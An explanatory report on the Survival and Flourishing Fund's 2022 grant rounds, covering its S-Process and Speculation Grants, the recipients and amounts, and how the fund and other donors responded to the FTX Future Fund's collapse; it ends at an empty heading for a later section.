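# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2022 grant rounds and the FTX collapse

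## What the Survival and Flourishing Fund is and how it chose grants in 2022

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants to groups working on AI safety and other risks to humanity's future. It listed 60 grants, worth about $18.2 million, from its two rounds in 2022. The second round was closing in November when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. The bankruptcy ended the FTX Future Fund, a much larger funder of the same field. AI safety groups suddenly had fewer donors, and SFF was one of those still giving.

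The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, finds people to evaluate them and passes their recommendations to donors, who decide what to give. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports work on threats to humanity's survival. BERI's money came from Jaan Tallinn. SFF also has its own donor-advised fund (an account inside a public charity from which the holder recommends gifts) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. SFF calls donors whose money is allocated in a round "Funders", and Tallinn was the only Funder in both 2022 rounds.

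Tallinn helped create Skype. In his published statement of priorities, he ranks reducing existential risks from advanced technologies such as AI first, and says he will probably pass on popular causes such as education. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who did AI research at the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded BERI. He also set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop its method of choosing grants.

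In 2022 SFF could pay only charities, which was awkward for a field with many small, young projects. When the fund was new, a forum notice, *Survival and Flourishing Fund Applications closing in 3 days*, told applicants that they had to belong to a charity, start one or find one to sponsor them. This is why SFF's grant lists have a column headed "Receiving Charity". In the first 2022 round, the prediction-market site Manifold Markets got $343,000 through Rethink Charity, and the Alignment in Complex Systems research group got $425,000 through an association called Epistea. SFF sent smaller projects with no institutional home to a sister body, SFP, according to the *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022). For-profit companies became eligible only with the *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023).

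### The S-Process

SFF uses the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", to turn people's judgements into dollar amounts. The fullest account of it is *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who evaluated applications in the second half of 2021. Six people divided $9.6 million in that round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) published a shorter description with its first 2022 results. It has the same main parts, so Mowshowitz's details are probably a good guide to 2022 too, allowing for changes to the software.

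A round starts with the choice of evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders. In 2021 Tallinn approached people he thought suitable, then chose the final group using a few rules of thumb (varied perspectives, a mix of new and experienced people) and some deliberate randomness. In the 2021 round, Recommenders declared their conflicts of interest and the group voted on each one. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not fund it. Five people served as Recommenders in the first round of 2022, 2022-H1.

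Every Recommender then gives each applicant a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given what the applicant has already received in the simulation. The 2021 software had three settings for the curve: the value of the first dollar, the number of dollars the applicant could usefully receive, and how much the curve bends between those points, which by default was not at all. Recommenders could also assign value to "hold", a fictitious applicant that represented keeping the money until a later round.

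The members then debate their disagreements. The 2021 group met four times, for hours each time, and voted on which disagreements to prioritize. Members kept revising their curves until the last meeting, when the numbers became final.

Tallinn gave each Recommender a value function, just as the Recommenders did for applicants. It specified how much he valued deferring to that person on how to spend the next dollar. The differences between Recommenders were moderate. In 2021, the one who directed the most money had about twice as much as the one who directed the least.

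Once both sets of curves are in place, the software allocates the money. It simulates the Recommenders taking turns, each giving $1,000 to the applicant they value most at the margin, until the money runs out. Because this takes no human effort, everyone can see how the grants would change if Tallinn trusted one Recommender more and another less. These hypothetical runs are the "simulation" in the process's name. In 2022-H1, Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts by hand. He could still make grants that the process had not endorsed.

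In a hypothetical example, Tallinn delegates $300,000 to each of two Recommenders, A and B, and groups X, Y and Z apply. A thinks the first dollar to X does 10 units of good, and that the value of each additional dollar falls evenly to zero at $400,000. A thinks the first dollar to Y does 5 units of good, with the value falling evenly to zero at $200,000. A sees no value in funding Z. B values only Z, and thinks it could use more than $300,000.

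A's first $200,000 all goes to X, because until that point another dollar to X is worth more than the first dollar to Y. After that, the value of another dollar falls at the same rate for both, so the remaining $100,000 is split evenly. X ends up with $250,000 and Y with $50,000, and the last dollar to each is worth 3.75 units. All of B's $300,000 goes to Z.

So Z gets the largest of the three grants, although half the panel would have given it nothing. The amounts would be the same if A thought Z harmful, since A's curve cannot go below zero. They also don't depend on whether B's units mean the same thing as A's, because the software never has to compare them. This is why the Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that its lists do not represent the group's "average" opinion. It says the system favours things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". A large grant in the 2022 lists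 may mean that five recommenders admired an organisation or that only one did.

### For and against one enthusiast being enough

The design has several advantages. A committee that votes tends to reject proposals that only one member understands. In AI safety, where it takes a long time to learn which research is useful, the occasional proposal with one informed supporter may well be the one worth funding. The pooled approach also finds more to fund. Mowshowitz reports that any of the 2021 Recommenders, given the whole budget alone, would have returned a substantial part of it, while together they came close to spending it all. He also liked the curves because they forced people to be concrete. A conflict of interest does less damage than it would on an ordinary panel, because another Recommender can support the applicant.

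His complaints are more interesting, partly because he thought his colleagues able and honest and blamed the set-up.

One is that an applicant can get a larger grant by asking for more. If Y persuades A that it could use $400,000 instead of $200,000, its curve falls half as fast, and A's money now splits at about $233,000 for X and $67,000 for Y. Y's grant has grown by a third, although A values the first dollar to Y no more than before. Mowshowitz believed he had seen this happen. He regretted giving too little to the Topos Institute, a mathematical research group he was excited about, and attributed this to the default curves and Topos's reasonable request. A Recommender can change the curve's shape to compensate, but he thought nobody had come close to correcting for the effect fully.

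Mowshowitz also thought the process favoured insiders, meaning people with ties to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. SFF has no formal link to the movement, but most of its 2021 money went to organisations with explicit effective altruist branding. Insiders knew that the fund existed and what a good application looked like. Recommenders short of time relied on whom they knew and gave a familiar label the benefit of the doubt. Close ties could also hurt an applicant. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from evaluating Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and reckoned that this cost Lightcone a decent sum.

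Much of this was due to a shortage of time. Only some applicants were investigated, usually by one person for a few hours at most, and Mowshowitz wrote that for several six- or seven-figure grants there was "remarkably little backing those decisions up". He wanted paid staff to do preliminary research on every applicant before the Recommenders began.

The process could also fund harmful projects through the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several people decides for everybody because any one of them can act alone. Mowshowitz strongly objected to a grant for the AI Objectives project at the Foresight Institute, which he considered the one harmful grant of the round, but it went through. He proposed letting Recommenders enter negative numbers, visible to the others, so that they could at least see each other's objections. This would not settle how much of another Recommender's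 money an objector should be able to block, and he admitted that every mathematical fix he had tried created bad strategic incentives.

SFF does not appear to have answered the essay point by point, but it did change its practice on harm. The 2021 round started with a rule that let one objector keep a grant off the public list, though the money would still go out. The Recommenders unanimously gave up that power because anyone who declined to use it would have seemed to endorse the grant. In the 2022-H1 list, an asterisk marks each grant that a Recommender wished to disown publicly. Only one grant has it, $100,000 to the Earth Law Center. The asterisk discloses the objection but does not change the allocation. As for insiders and time, Mowshowitz himself was soon urging charities outside the movement to apply, with $200,000 of Tallinn's money to give out under a new scheme.

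Oliver Habryka built the S-Process with SFF and served alongside Mowshowitz in 2021. He later complained on the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that SFF's small board had been risk averse and opinionated about which grants it would allow.

### Speculation Grants

Each 2022 round took months. Applications for the first closed on 28 February for money due by the end of June, according to the *SFF-2022-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022). Speculation Grants were a new scheme for applicants who could not wait. According to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, SFF and Tallinn picked about 20 volunteers, gave them budgets totalling about $4 million, and let each approve grants alone. The money could arrive as little as a week after the request. Applicants still had to file a full application, and the grant would be judged retrospectively in the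 next S-Process round.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, was among the volunteers. Aaronson (2022), in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, told his blog's readers that he had $200,000 to direct and asked for pitches. Recipients had to be registered charities in the United States or Britain, and SFF would pay them on his advice. He said he would leave AI risk to others at SFF because they already covered it well. Two weeks later, after receiving more than twenty pitches, he announced in *Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant WINNERS!* that he had directed the entire sum to nine mathematics and science programmes for school pupils. He acknowledged that other causes might rank higher globally, and that some of his friends would put AI first. But he said that he could judge this subject, and that the programmes had so little money that $10,000 was often a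 windfall.

One of the nine was AddisCoder, which teaches programming to secondary-school students in Ethiopia. Aaronson gave it a Speculation Grant of $30,000. The 2022-H1 list shows "$5,000 ($30,000)" for AddisCoder, with the round's recommendation first and the Speculation Grant in brackets. SFF subtracts this advance from the recommendation and pays any remainder, so the applicant receives the larger of the two amounts in total. AddisCoder kept its $30,000 and received nothing more. The Language Model Safety Fund, listed at "$582,000 ($340,000)", was due another $242,000.

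All four $5,000 entries in that list belong to groups with larger advances, so the $5,000 may not be the lukewarm verdict on Aaronson's choice that it appears to be. Such a verdict would be predictable, though, given what Tallinn says about education.

The figure may be a token amount. Later in 2022, a family foundation that had read about Aaronson's grants asked for his advice, and Aaronson reports that it gave the AddisCoder programme a further $30,000.

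SFF has an unusual way of replenishing volunteers' budgets. It tracks each Speculation Grant as an "impact future", a non-binding entry that later raises the budget of the volunteer who made the grant by an amount that depends on how the next round rates it. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, a page last updated in February 2025, gives an example. Alice has $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves her $150,000. In the next round, the Recommenders' curves rate that $50,000 as equal in value to $33,000 if every dollar were worth as much as the round's best dollar. Tallinn has chosen a total sum for topping up budgets, and the software divides it in proportion to these ratings. If his sum is three times the ratings' total, Alice gets $99,000 and her budget rises to $249,000. If his sum equals the total, she gets $33,000 and ends up with $183,000, less than she started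 with. The money is not hers, so she gains or loses only influence over later grants.

A commenter on SFF's forum post *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* saw a flaw in this. A grant might have a 10 per cent chance of looking far better than all the others combined, but enough potential for accidental damage to be bad on balance. If a rating cannot fall below zero, a disastrous grant reduces Alice's budget no more than a useless one, while a very successful one could bring her most of the top-up money. If the top-up sum were $4 million, an invented figure, a 10 per cent chance of getting nearly all of it would be worth almost $400,000 in future budget, and she would be risking $50,000. Alice has even more reason to make the grant if every other volunteer has refused it, because she would not have to share the top-up money it earned.

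SFF's rules partly address this problem. SFF warns that a poorly rated grant can hurt the reputation of the person who recommended it. It also treats the volunteers' choices as non-binding suggestions and reserves the right to change how budgets settle. Jackpots that large may also be rare in practice. Mowshowitz noticed that no Recommender in 2021 entered values that differed by orders of magnitude, even though he thought their real beliefs should have, and ratings that close together would spread the top-up money widely. But these safeguards depend on habit and goodwill, and the formula itself still has no way to penalize anyone for harm.

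## Who received money in 2022 and how much

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended 32 grants in the first round of 2022 and 28 in the second. In the consolidated table on its website, the grants total $8,723,000 for the first round and $9,499,000 for the second, or $18,222,000 for the year. The second round had six Recommenders, one more than the first. Three of them (Nick Hay, Alyssa Vance and Scott Garrabrant) let SFF publish their names in its *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022).

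The twelve largest grants took 53 per cent of the money. Half of the 60 grants were for less than $200,000.

| Recipient | Round | Amount | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | H2 | $2,179,000 | Research on aligning AI with human interests |
| Redwood Research | H1 | $1,274,000 | Technical AI safety research, including experiments on language models |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | H2 | $1,000,000 | Ran the forum LessWrong and offices for people working on AI risk |
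| Alpenglow | H1 | $908,000 | Advised the British government on extreme risks, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Topos Institute | H2 | $653,000 | Mathematical research |
| Nonlinear | H1 | $599,000 | Helped to start and support AI safety projects |
| Language Model Safety Fund | H1 | $582,000 | Research on misalignment in language models |
| AI Impacts | H2 | $546,000 | Research on when and how advanced AI might arrive |
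| Fund for Alignment Research | H2 | $524,000 | Supplied engineers to AI safety researchers |
| 1Day Sooner | H1 | $500,000 | Represented volunteers for trials that infect people on purpose to test vaccines |
| Pronatalist.org | H2 | $482,000 | Encouraged people to have more children |
| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | H1 | $461,000 | Built software for estimates and forecasts |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) got 12 per cent of the year's money and nearly a quarter of the second round's. It looked for techniques that could work in both existing and future machine learning systems, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022). Good Ventures is a foundation that pays for grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,250,000 for ARC over two years in November 2022, less than SFF's grant.

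The Language Model Safety Fund and the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) are probably the same organisation. Good Ventures lists a $425,800 grant to the Language Model Safety Fund so that the researcher Ethan Perez could hire four engineers to work on misalignment in language models. Open Philanthropy lists the same sum, for the same four engineers, under FAR's name. FAR's job notice for an *Operations Manager* (2022) names Perez as an adviser and Players Philanthropy Fund as the project's host charity, which also received SFF's money for the Language Model Safety Fund. FAR expected to become independent, and in SFF's second round it had its own charity.

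If they are one organization, FAR received $1,106,000 from SFF in 2022, behind only ARC and Redwood. *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research* explains that its founders started FAR because they had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted collaborators but had no institution through which to recruit them. Topos, which Zvi Mowshowitz regretted underfunding in 2021, comes next, with $1,050,000 from two grants.

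The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking, was the receiving charity for $1,615,000 in the second round, or 17 per cent of the total. Of this, $450,000 was for CFAR itself, and the rest was for Lightcone, a programme of rationality meetups and the independent researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand. Andrew Critch, who set up SFF, also co-founded CFAR, which suggests how small this community was. He is not among the three named Recommenders.

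Fifteen of the 60 groups had already received Speculation Grants, worth $1.4 million in all, before the results came out. Lightcone received the largest, $400,000, and the meetups programme received its full $140,000 in advance.

### What the money was for

SFF does not sort its 2022 grants by cause, and their stated purpose is nearly always "general support", so any breakdown by cause depends on judgements about the recipients. For a later round, the forum post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigned each organisation to one or two causes based on its website. The table below instead counts each grant in full under the recipient's main activity in 2022.

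"AI governance" includes research on how AI is likely to develop. A group that worked on several catastrophic risks counts under "other catastrophic risks", even if AI was one of them. "Community and rationality" covers forecasting projects and groups that mainly served effective altruists or the rationalists around LessWrong.

| Purpose | Grants | Amount | Share | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
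| Technical AI safety | 8 | $5,472,000 | 30% | Alignment Research Center, Redwood Research, Language Model Safety Fund, Fund for Alignment Research, Alignment in Complex Systems, Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs, BERI-CHAI Collaboration, BERI-ALL Collaboration |
| AI governance | 6 | $975,000 | 5% | AI Impacts, SaferAI, The Future Society, Modeling Cooperation, AIES 2022 conference, Oxford China Policy Lab |
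| Other catastrophic risks | 10 | $3,053,000 | 17% | Alpenglow, 1Day Sooner, Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, Simon Institute, Median Group, Legal Priorities Project, Existential Risk Observatory, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, RADVAC |
| Community and rationality | 12 | $3,958,000 | 22% | Lightcone, Nonlinear, Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, CFAR, Social Science Prediction Platform, Manifold Markets, CEEALAR, Longview Philanthropy, Rethink Priorities, Rationality Meetups, Generation Pledge, Elizabeth Van Nostrand |
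| Everything else | 24 | $4,764,000 | 26% | Topos Institute (twice), Pronatalist.org, Center for Election Science and 20 others |

By this rule, 35 per cent of the money went to work specifically on AI. That is a low estimate. Lightcone and Nonlinear are counted under "community", though concern about AI was a large part of why they existed. Topos is counted as mathematics, though a donor might fund it in the hope that better mathematics will make AI systems easier to understand. Including these three and the seven groups that dealt with AI alongside other dangers raises the share to about 62 per cent. The true figure probably lies in between, so AI was the largest single interest of the two rounds.

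The 5 per cent for AI governance is the least certain figure in the table. Alpenglow worked on AI policy as well as pandemics, and its grant was nearly as large as the whole category. The only first-round grant in the category is $38,000 for a conference on AI and ethics, which makes it look as though SFF became interested in the subject only halfway through the year. Counting Alpenglow's grant under AI governance would remove that impression.

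Technical AI safety received 26 per cent of the money in the first round and 34 per cent in the second. Without the grant to ARC, which was trying to align advanced AI, its share would have fallen to 14 per cent. In the second round, Tallinn also gave $170,000 for Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs, an attempt to prove that advanced AI cannot be aligned.

Much of the money for other catastrophic risks went to preparing for disasters or advising governments about them. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters got $427,000 to work on ways to feed people if a disaster such as nuclear war ruined harvests. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works with the United Nations, got $381,000. One of the community grants was $224,000 for CEEALAR, formerly the EA Hotel, which gives effective altruists cheap lodging while they study or work on projects.

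The grants to Whylome ($345,000), the University of Wisconsin–Madison ($309,000) and Consequence Foundries ($168,000) are in the last category mainly because SFF's entries for them do not describe any project. Together they are 4.5 per cent of the year's money, too little to change the overall breakdown.

### The grants furthest from AI

Tallinn's priorities guide the rounds, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund tells its assessors that they are free to support applications outside them.

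The $482,000 grant to Pronatalist.org is the largest with no obvious connection to AI or to any sudden catastrophe. Pronatalists see falling birth rates as a threat to civilisation, which could reasonably interest a fund concerned with humanity's long-term survival. But falling birth rates do their damage over generations, and a donor who expects powerful AI within decades has more urgent concerns. SFF published no reasons for the grant. The amount is weak evidence of what the whole panel thought, because one enthusiastic member is enough to produce a large grant. A volunteer had separately given the group a $50,000 Speculation Grant, so it may have had more than one supporter. None of the six panel members publicly disowned this grant or any other in the second round.

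Groups working on American politics received another $701,000, all in the second round. The Center for Election Science got $437,000. It campaigns for approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like and the one with the most votes wins. The Constructive Dialogue Institute, which teaches people to talk across political divides, got $196,000, and the Unite America Institute got $68,000 for its work on election reform. These grants are linked to survival only indirectly, in that better elections might produce governments that handle new technologies more sensibly, but the same argument would justify almost any political reform.

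Several grants went to groups trying to change how science works. The largest was $389,000 for Convergent Research, which helps set up independent organisations that build research tools or work in neglected areas of science. Eric and Wendy Schmidt had spun it off, according to Fortune (2023), and the receiving charity on SFF's list is a Schmidt fund. PARPA, a private attempt to copy US government agencies for ambitious research, got $200,000. The Good Science Project, which campaigns for better research funding, got $70,000. The Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own laws and institutions, got $261,000.

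The Earth Law Center, which wants the law to recognise rights for rivers, oceans and other parts of nature, received a $100,000 grant, having already received $30,000 from SFF in 2019. One Recommender publicly disowned the 2022 grant, which SFF marked with an asterisk on its list, using one asterisk per objector. SFF disclosed neither the person's name nor their reasons, so the objection may have been to the cause, the organisation or something else.

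### How the totals compare

Other totals for 2022 are in circulation, partly because some grant amounts changed after SFF first announced them. SFF's original first-round list adds up to $8,588,000. Five groups on it had Speculation Grants larger than the round's recommendations, and the consolidated table uses the larger amounts, which adds $135,000. The Foresight Institute, for example, went from $15,000 to $80,000. The original second-round list adds up to $9,549,000, but Longview Philanthropy's $200,000 later became $150,000. The Oxford China Policy Lab's $10,000 should have risen to $13,645, the amount of its Speculation Grant, but the consolidated table still lists $10,000.

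The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* give round totals of $8.063 million and $10 million, for a combined $18.063 million. The first figure is $660,000 below the consolidated list, a gap that equals the round's Speculation Grants excluding $75,000 for 1Day Sooner. SFF was probably counting only the money still to be paid once the round ended, and may have overlooked one of these advances or recorded it later. No published source shows whether the $10 million is a rounded figure or includes grants missing from the list, which is possible because SFF had said it might add some.

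SFF has also used a figure of about $16 million for 2022. This may date from before the second round was final, when SFF expected to distribute $8 million in that round. Adding that to the first round's $8.063 million gives $16.063 million. The gap of roughly $2 million may also have some other cause.

The two rounds together stayed below $20 million on any of these counts, so "tens of millions" overstates them. The lists also record what was recommended, which may differ from what was paid. SFF warned in its second-round announcement that some grants might not happen if they proved too difficult or slow to arrange, and the amounts could still change, as Longview's reduction shows.

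Tallinn himself reported a higher total for 2022, $23 million of "endpoint grants", or $22.9 million after administrative costs. Endpoint grants are his term for money that reaches an organisation doing the work rather than one that passes it on. The total covers all his giving, including gifts unrelated to any SFF round.

It is not always clear whether a recipient is an endpoint or an intermediary. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2022) included $1.9 million for groups that make their own grants, and conceded that some of it probably did not belong. Longview is similarly hard to classify for 2022 because it both advises donors and makes grants.

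Tallinn's total is about $4.8 million more than the two SFF lists, but the difference doesn't reliably measure what he gave elsewhere that year. Some second-round grants may have gone out only in 2023. He had also said that his 2021 numbers left out a substantial charitable project, which he might report retroactively in a later year.

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn publicly committed to making endpoint grants each year from 2020 to 2024 worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The lowest price in 2022 was $993.64, so he owed about $19.9 million. His $23 million exceeded that by roughly $3 million. The SFF rounds alone would have left him about $1.7 million short, even if he had paid every listed grant before the end of December.

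The formula uses ether's lowest price of the year, so a brief crash can reduce the pledge but a brief boom cannot raise it. The pledge can also move in the opposite direction to the market. Ether lost about two-thirds of its value during 2022, but Tallinn's minimum was 38 per cent higher than in 2021 because ether's 2021 low, at the start of that year, was only $718.11. The 2022 low came in June, five months before FTX failed, so the turmoil in November did not reduce his pledge.

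## What SFF did when the FTX Future Fund collapsed

The FTX Future Fund funded projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It was part of FTX's charitable foundation, and its money came from FTX and the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It opened its call for applications on 28 February 2022, the day applications closed for SFF's first round of the year.

The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that June that it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in its first four months. That was more than seven times what SFF's two rounds listed for the whole year. More than half of the Future Fund's money, $73 million, went to 25 grants and investments that its own staff had found.

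The open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks. The fund accepted 69 of them, for about $26 million. Its staff had hoped to hear from technology founders who were new to the field, but most of the applications they liked came from people who already worked on these problems or belonged to the effective altruism community, much the same people SFF drew on.

The remaining $31 million came through regranting. The fund gave more than 100 people their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. This resembled SFF's Speculation Grants but was much larger, with more than $100 million set aside for a six-month trial. Unlike SFF, the fund paid the people who chose the grants, based partly on whether its staff later supported the projects they had started.

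The FTX Future Fund's regranting favoured newcomers. In its launch notice, the fund warned that it was less likely to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist donors already supported (FTX Future Fund, 2022). About two-thirds of the regrants made by June were for less than $50,000, and many went to students or people changing careers, who probably had few other donors to turn to when the fund failed.

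The gap between the two funders was narrower in AI. The Future Fund had put $20 million into AI by June, two to three times what SFF gave to AI work in all of 2022, depending on which SFF grants count as AI work. But the Future Fund had also spent $34 million on effective altruism. Some of that money probably helped recruit people into AI safety, so the comparison may understate how much the field depended on FTX.

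### The collapse and the threat of clawbacks

In early November Binance, a rival exchange, sold its holding of FTX's main digital coin. The coin's price fell, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. FTX had used customers' money to prop up Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year.

The Future Fund's staff resigned on the evening of 10 November, American time, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their notice, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues apologised for the "difficult, painful, and stressful position" grantees were in and offered to answer questions in a personal capacity. Grantees still waiting for their money were unlikely to get it.

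A later summary of the resignation notice, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, puts the fund's commitments at about $160 million, nearly nine times the total of SFF's 2022 lists. The $160 million includes promises, so grantees had probably received less.

Grantees who had already been paid faced a different risk, a clawback, in which a bankrupt company demands back money it paid out before it failed. The risk was highest for payments received after about 11 August, roughly three months before the bankruptcy. Earlier payments were safer, but a claim on them was still possible. A charity that had already spent its grant on salaries might owe money it no longer had.

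Some grantees also felt that the money belonged to FTX's customers, regardless of the law. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued on 12 November that people should not harm themselves by returning money for work they had already done. Returning the money might not have been simple, since Open Philanthropy was unsure whether there would be legal barriers.

Someone suggested that Open Philanthropy promise to cover any clawbacks so that grantees could carry on with their work, but its staff did not expect to offer this. A commenter explained that such a promise could backfire, because a rich guarantor could make small grantees more attractive targets for lawsuits. If a student with no insurance negligently breaks someone's leg, the victim may not bother to sue, because the student cannot pay. If the student is insured, suing becomes worthwhile and the victim has less reason to settle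 for less.

In 2023 the managers of the bankrupt company sued over foundation-linked payments to life-science companies, alleging in one instance $3.25 million in harm to FTX. In *Jason's Shortform*, Jason thought the complaint reflected badly on everyone involved, but he was not convinced by its critical claims about what Nick Beckstead and a colleague had known. The case concerned companies, so it is little evidence of how the managers treated charities.

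### Groups that both funders supported

At least four groups on SFF's 2022 lists had also won money from the Future Fund by June.

| Recipient | SFF, 2022 | Future Fund, by June 2022 | What the Future Fund's money was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $150,000 | $15,000,000 | Longview's own grants, including for research on global priorities and nuclear weapons policy |
| Manifold Markets | $343,000 | $1,000,000 (an investment) | A prediction market that uses play money |
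| AI Impacts | $546,000 | Up to $250,000 | Repeating a 2016 survey of AI experts on when AI will outperform humans |
| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | $461,000 | $200,000 | Squiggle, a programming language for estimates |

Longview was going to give its $15 million to other groups, so they would bear most of the loss from any part that FTX had not paid. The other three stood to receive similar amounts from the two funders. The Future Fund committed up to $1.45 million to them, and SFF recommended $1.35 million.

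SFF's grants to Manifold and the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute were part of the first round, whose money was due by the end of June, so they cannot have been meant to replace FTX money. The Future Fund had also made all four of its commitments by June. If FTX paid them promptly, the money arrived before the riskiest period for clawbacks began.

### Whether the second round was a response

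Most of the timetable for SFF's second round of 2022 fell before the collapse, although the round can look like a rescue because its money was due by the end of November and it gave more than SFF had forecast. SFF set an application deadline of 30 August, ten weeks before the bankruptcy. It accepted late applications, but the Recommenders did not have to consider them, so most of the groups on the list had probably applied while the Future Fund still seemed secure.

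Groups that applied by 23 August could ask for an advance, called a Speculation Grant, and SFF expected to pay most of these early, by 11 October. Each volunteer could approve at most $200,000 for any one group, so at least two volunteers must have approved Lightcone's $400,000 advance.

The amounts in the final list are harder to date because it is not clear when the six Recommenders finalized their numbers. If they had finished by the start of November, the collapse did not affect the list. If they were still revising, they could have raised their marginal value functions for any applicant that had just lost FTX money, or put less value on holding money for a later round. Tallinn could adjust the amounts by hand in the first round, and he may have been able to in the second.

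The listed grants totalled about $1.5 million more than SFF's forecast of $8 million, but this is weak evidence that SFF was responding to the collapse. The forecast was a rough estimate, and a strong set of applicants could have persuaded the Recommenders to hold less back. The Alignment Research Center's $2,179,000 alone was larger than the excess. Even if all the extra money was a reaction to the collapse, it equalled only about 1 per cent of what the Future Fund had committed.

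### Larger budgets for Speculation Grants

SFF responded most clearly by expanding its Speculation Grants. Tallinn doubled the volunteers' budgets to meet the sudden need, and SFF invited groups that had lost FTX money to apply. On 3 December, Andrew Critch advertised the scheme in *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, a post on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. He wrote that many organisations had recently emailed SFF to ask about faster funding. The roughly 20 volunteers now had about $10 million between them, up from $4 million at the start.

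The doubling had probably happened by then, within about three weeks of the bankruptcy. It explains only part of the increase, since twice $4 million is $8 million. The rest may have come from top-ups for earlier grants. The average budget per volunteer had risen from about $200,000 to about $500,000.

The larger Speculation Grants may not have added money to the field. One commenter understood that the budget for SFF's main rounds would stay the same and that these grants would spend part of the next round's money early. That fits SFF's practice of subtracting such grants from its later recommendations.

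In the first round of 2022, SFF advanced about $735,000 to groups, and only $135,000 of that exceeded the round's eventual recommendations for them. Unless the advances influenced the recommendations, about four-fifths of the money would have reached the same groups anyway, a few months later.

Getting the money sooner could still matter a lot. A charity that cannot pay its staff in December may not survive to collect a grant the following summer, and SFF had not yet announced its next round. But if the total is fixed, money paid early to one group leaves less for the others. Whether Tallinn added anything overall depends on how much he gave in 2023.

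The volunteers also did not have to spend the larger budget. Groups on the 2022 lists had received $1.4 million in Speculation Grants, out of the original $4 million. At that rate, volunteers would spend about $3.5 million of a $10 million budget, although they may well have approved more in an emergency. They also had an incentive to choose groups that the next round's Recommenders would like, because the Recommenders' ratings would determine the volunteers' future budgets. That could have made them less willing to rescue an unfamiliar project.

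One commenter worried that giving emergency money only to people who had relied on Bankman-Fried would be unfair to those who had kept away from FTX. Some of them might have had private doubts about him or judged his business better than others did, and their caution would have gone unrewarded. SFF's scheme largely avoided this problem because any eligible charity could apply at any time of year.

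The gap was bigger for individuals, because SFF's rule of paying only charities excluded many of the people the Future Fund had supported. Of the Future Fund's 262 grants and investments by June, 119 were for less than $50,000 each and totaled about $2 million. Replacing all 119 would have cost less than SFF's grant to the Alignment Research Center.

### What other funders offered

Nonlinear, one of SFF's larger grantees that year, announced a small emergency fund on 13 November, two days after the bankruptcy, and welcomed donations to it. The fund may have been able to help some of the people SFF could not, since one forum commenter believed that Nonlinear could arrange grants to individuals in the United States.

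Open Philanthropy had far more money and still expected to spend billions of dollars on long-term causes over the coming decades. Its first reaction, on 10 November, was to pause most new commitments in this area for about a month. Its available capital had fallen over the previous year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped, and it now expected many more groups to need its help. It planned to be more selective but had not decided by how much.

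On 16 November Open Philanthropy invited applications from FTX grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community. Grantees could apply if FTX had never paid them, if they wanted to set aside the money they had received so that they could return it, or if they did not want to pay staff with money that FTX's creditors might reclaim. The form was short, and according to one applicant, the instructions were to submit old proposals and not write anything new.

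Open Philanthropy didn't commit to a total amount or guarantee anyone a grant. It would judge applicants by the same standard as its other long-term grants, and warned that a sizeable fraction might be turned down. Because the loss was so sudden, it planned to give some weight to stability. It would handle urgent and clearly strong cases first. It aimed to answer other applicants by their deadlines, or within six weeks if there was no hurry, though borderline cases might take longer. SFF's Speculation Grants could be much quicker than Open Philanthropy's process.

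Forum users disagreed about how selective the remaining donors should be. One argued that a project did not deserve replacement funding merely because FTX had once supported it. He suggested that weaker projects could get about three months of funding to help their staff move on, which would be cheaper than funding them for a year or more with no new donor in sight.

Another person thought donors should ask the Future Fund's former staff which grants they were most enthusiastic about, because the staff had already done much of the work of judging them. He also pointed out that the field had lost only money, not people or ideas. An extra dollar should therefore do more good than before the collapse. If so, there was a good case for SFF to spend some of its next round early, but only if the shortage was going to ease. If other donors did not come forward, the same groups would need the money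 just as badly a year later.

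## How SFF's role changed from 2023 to 2026

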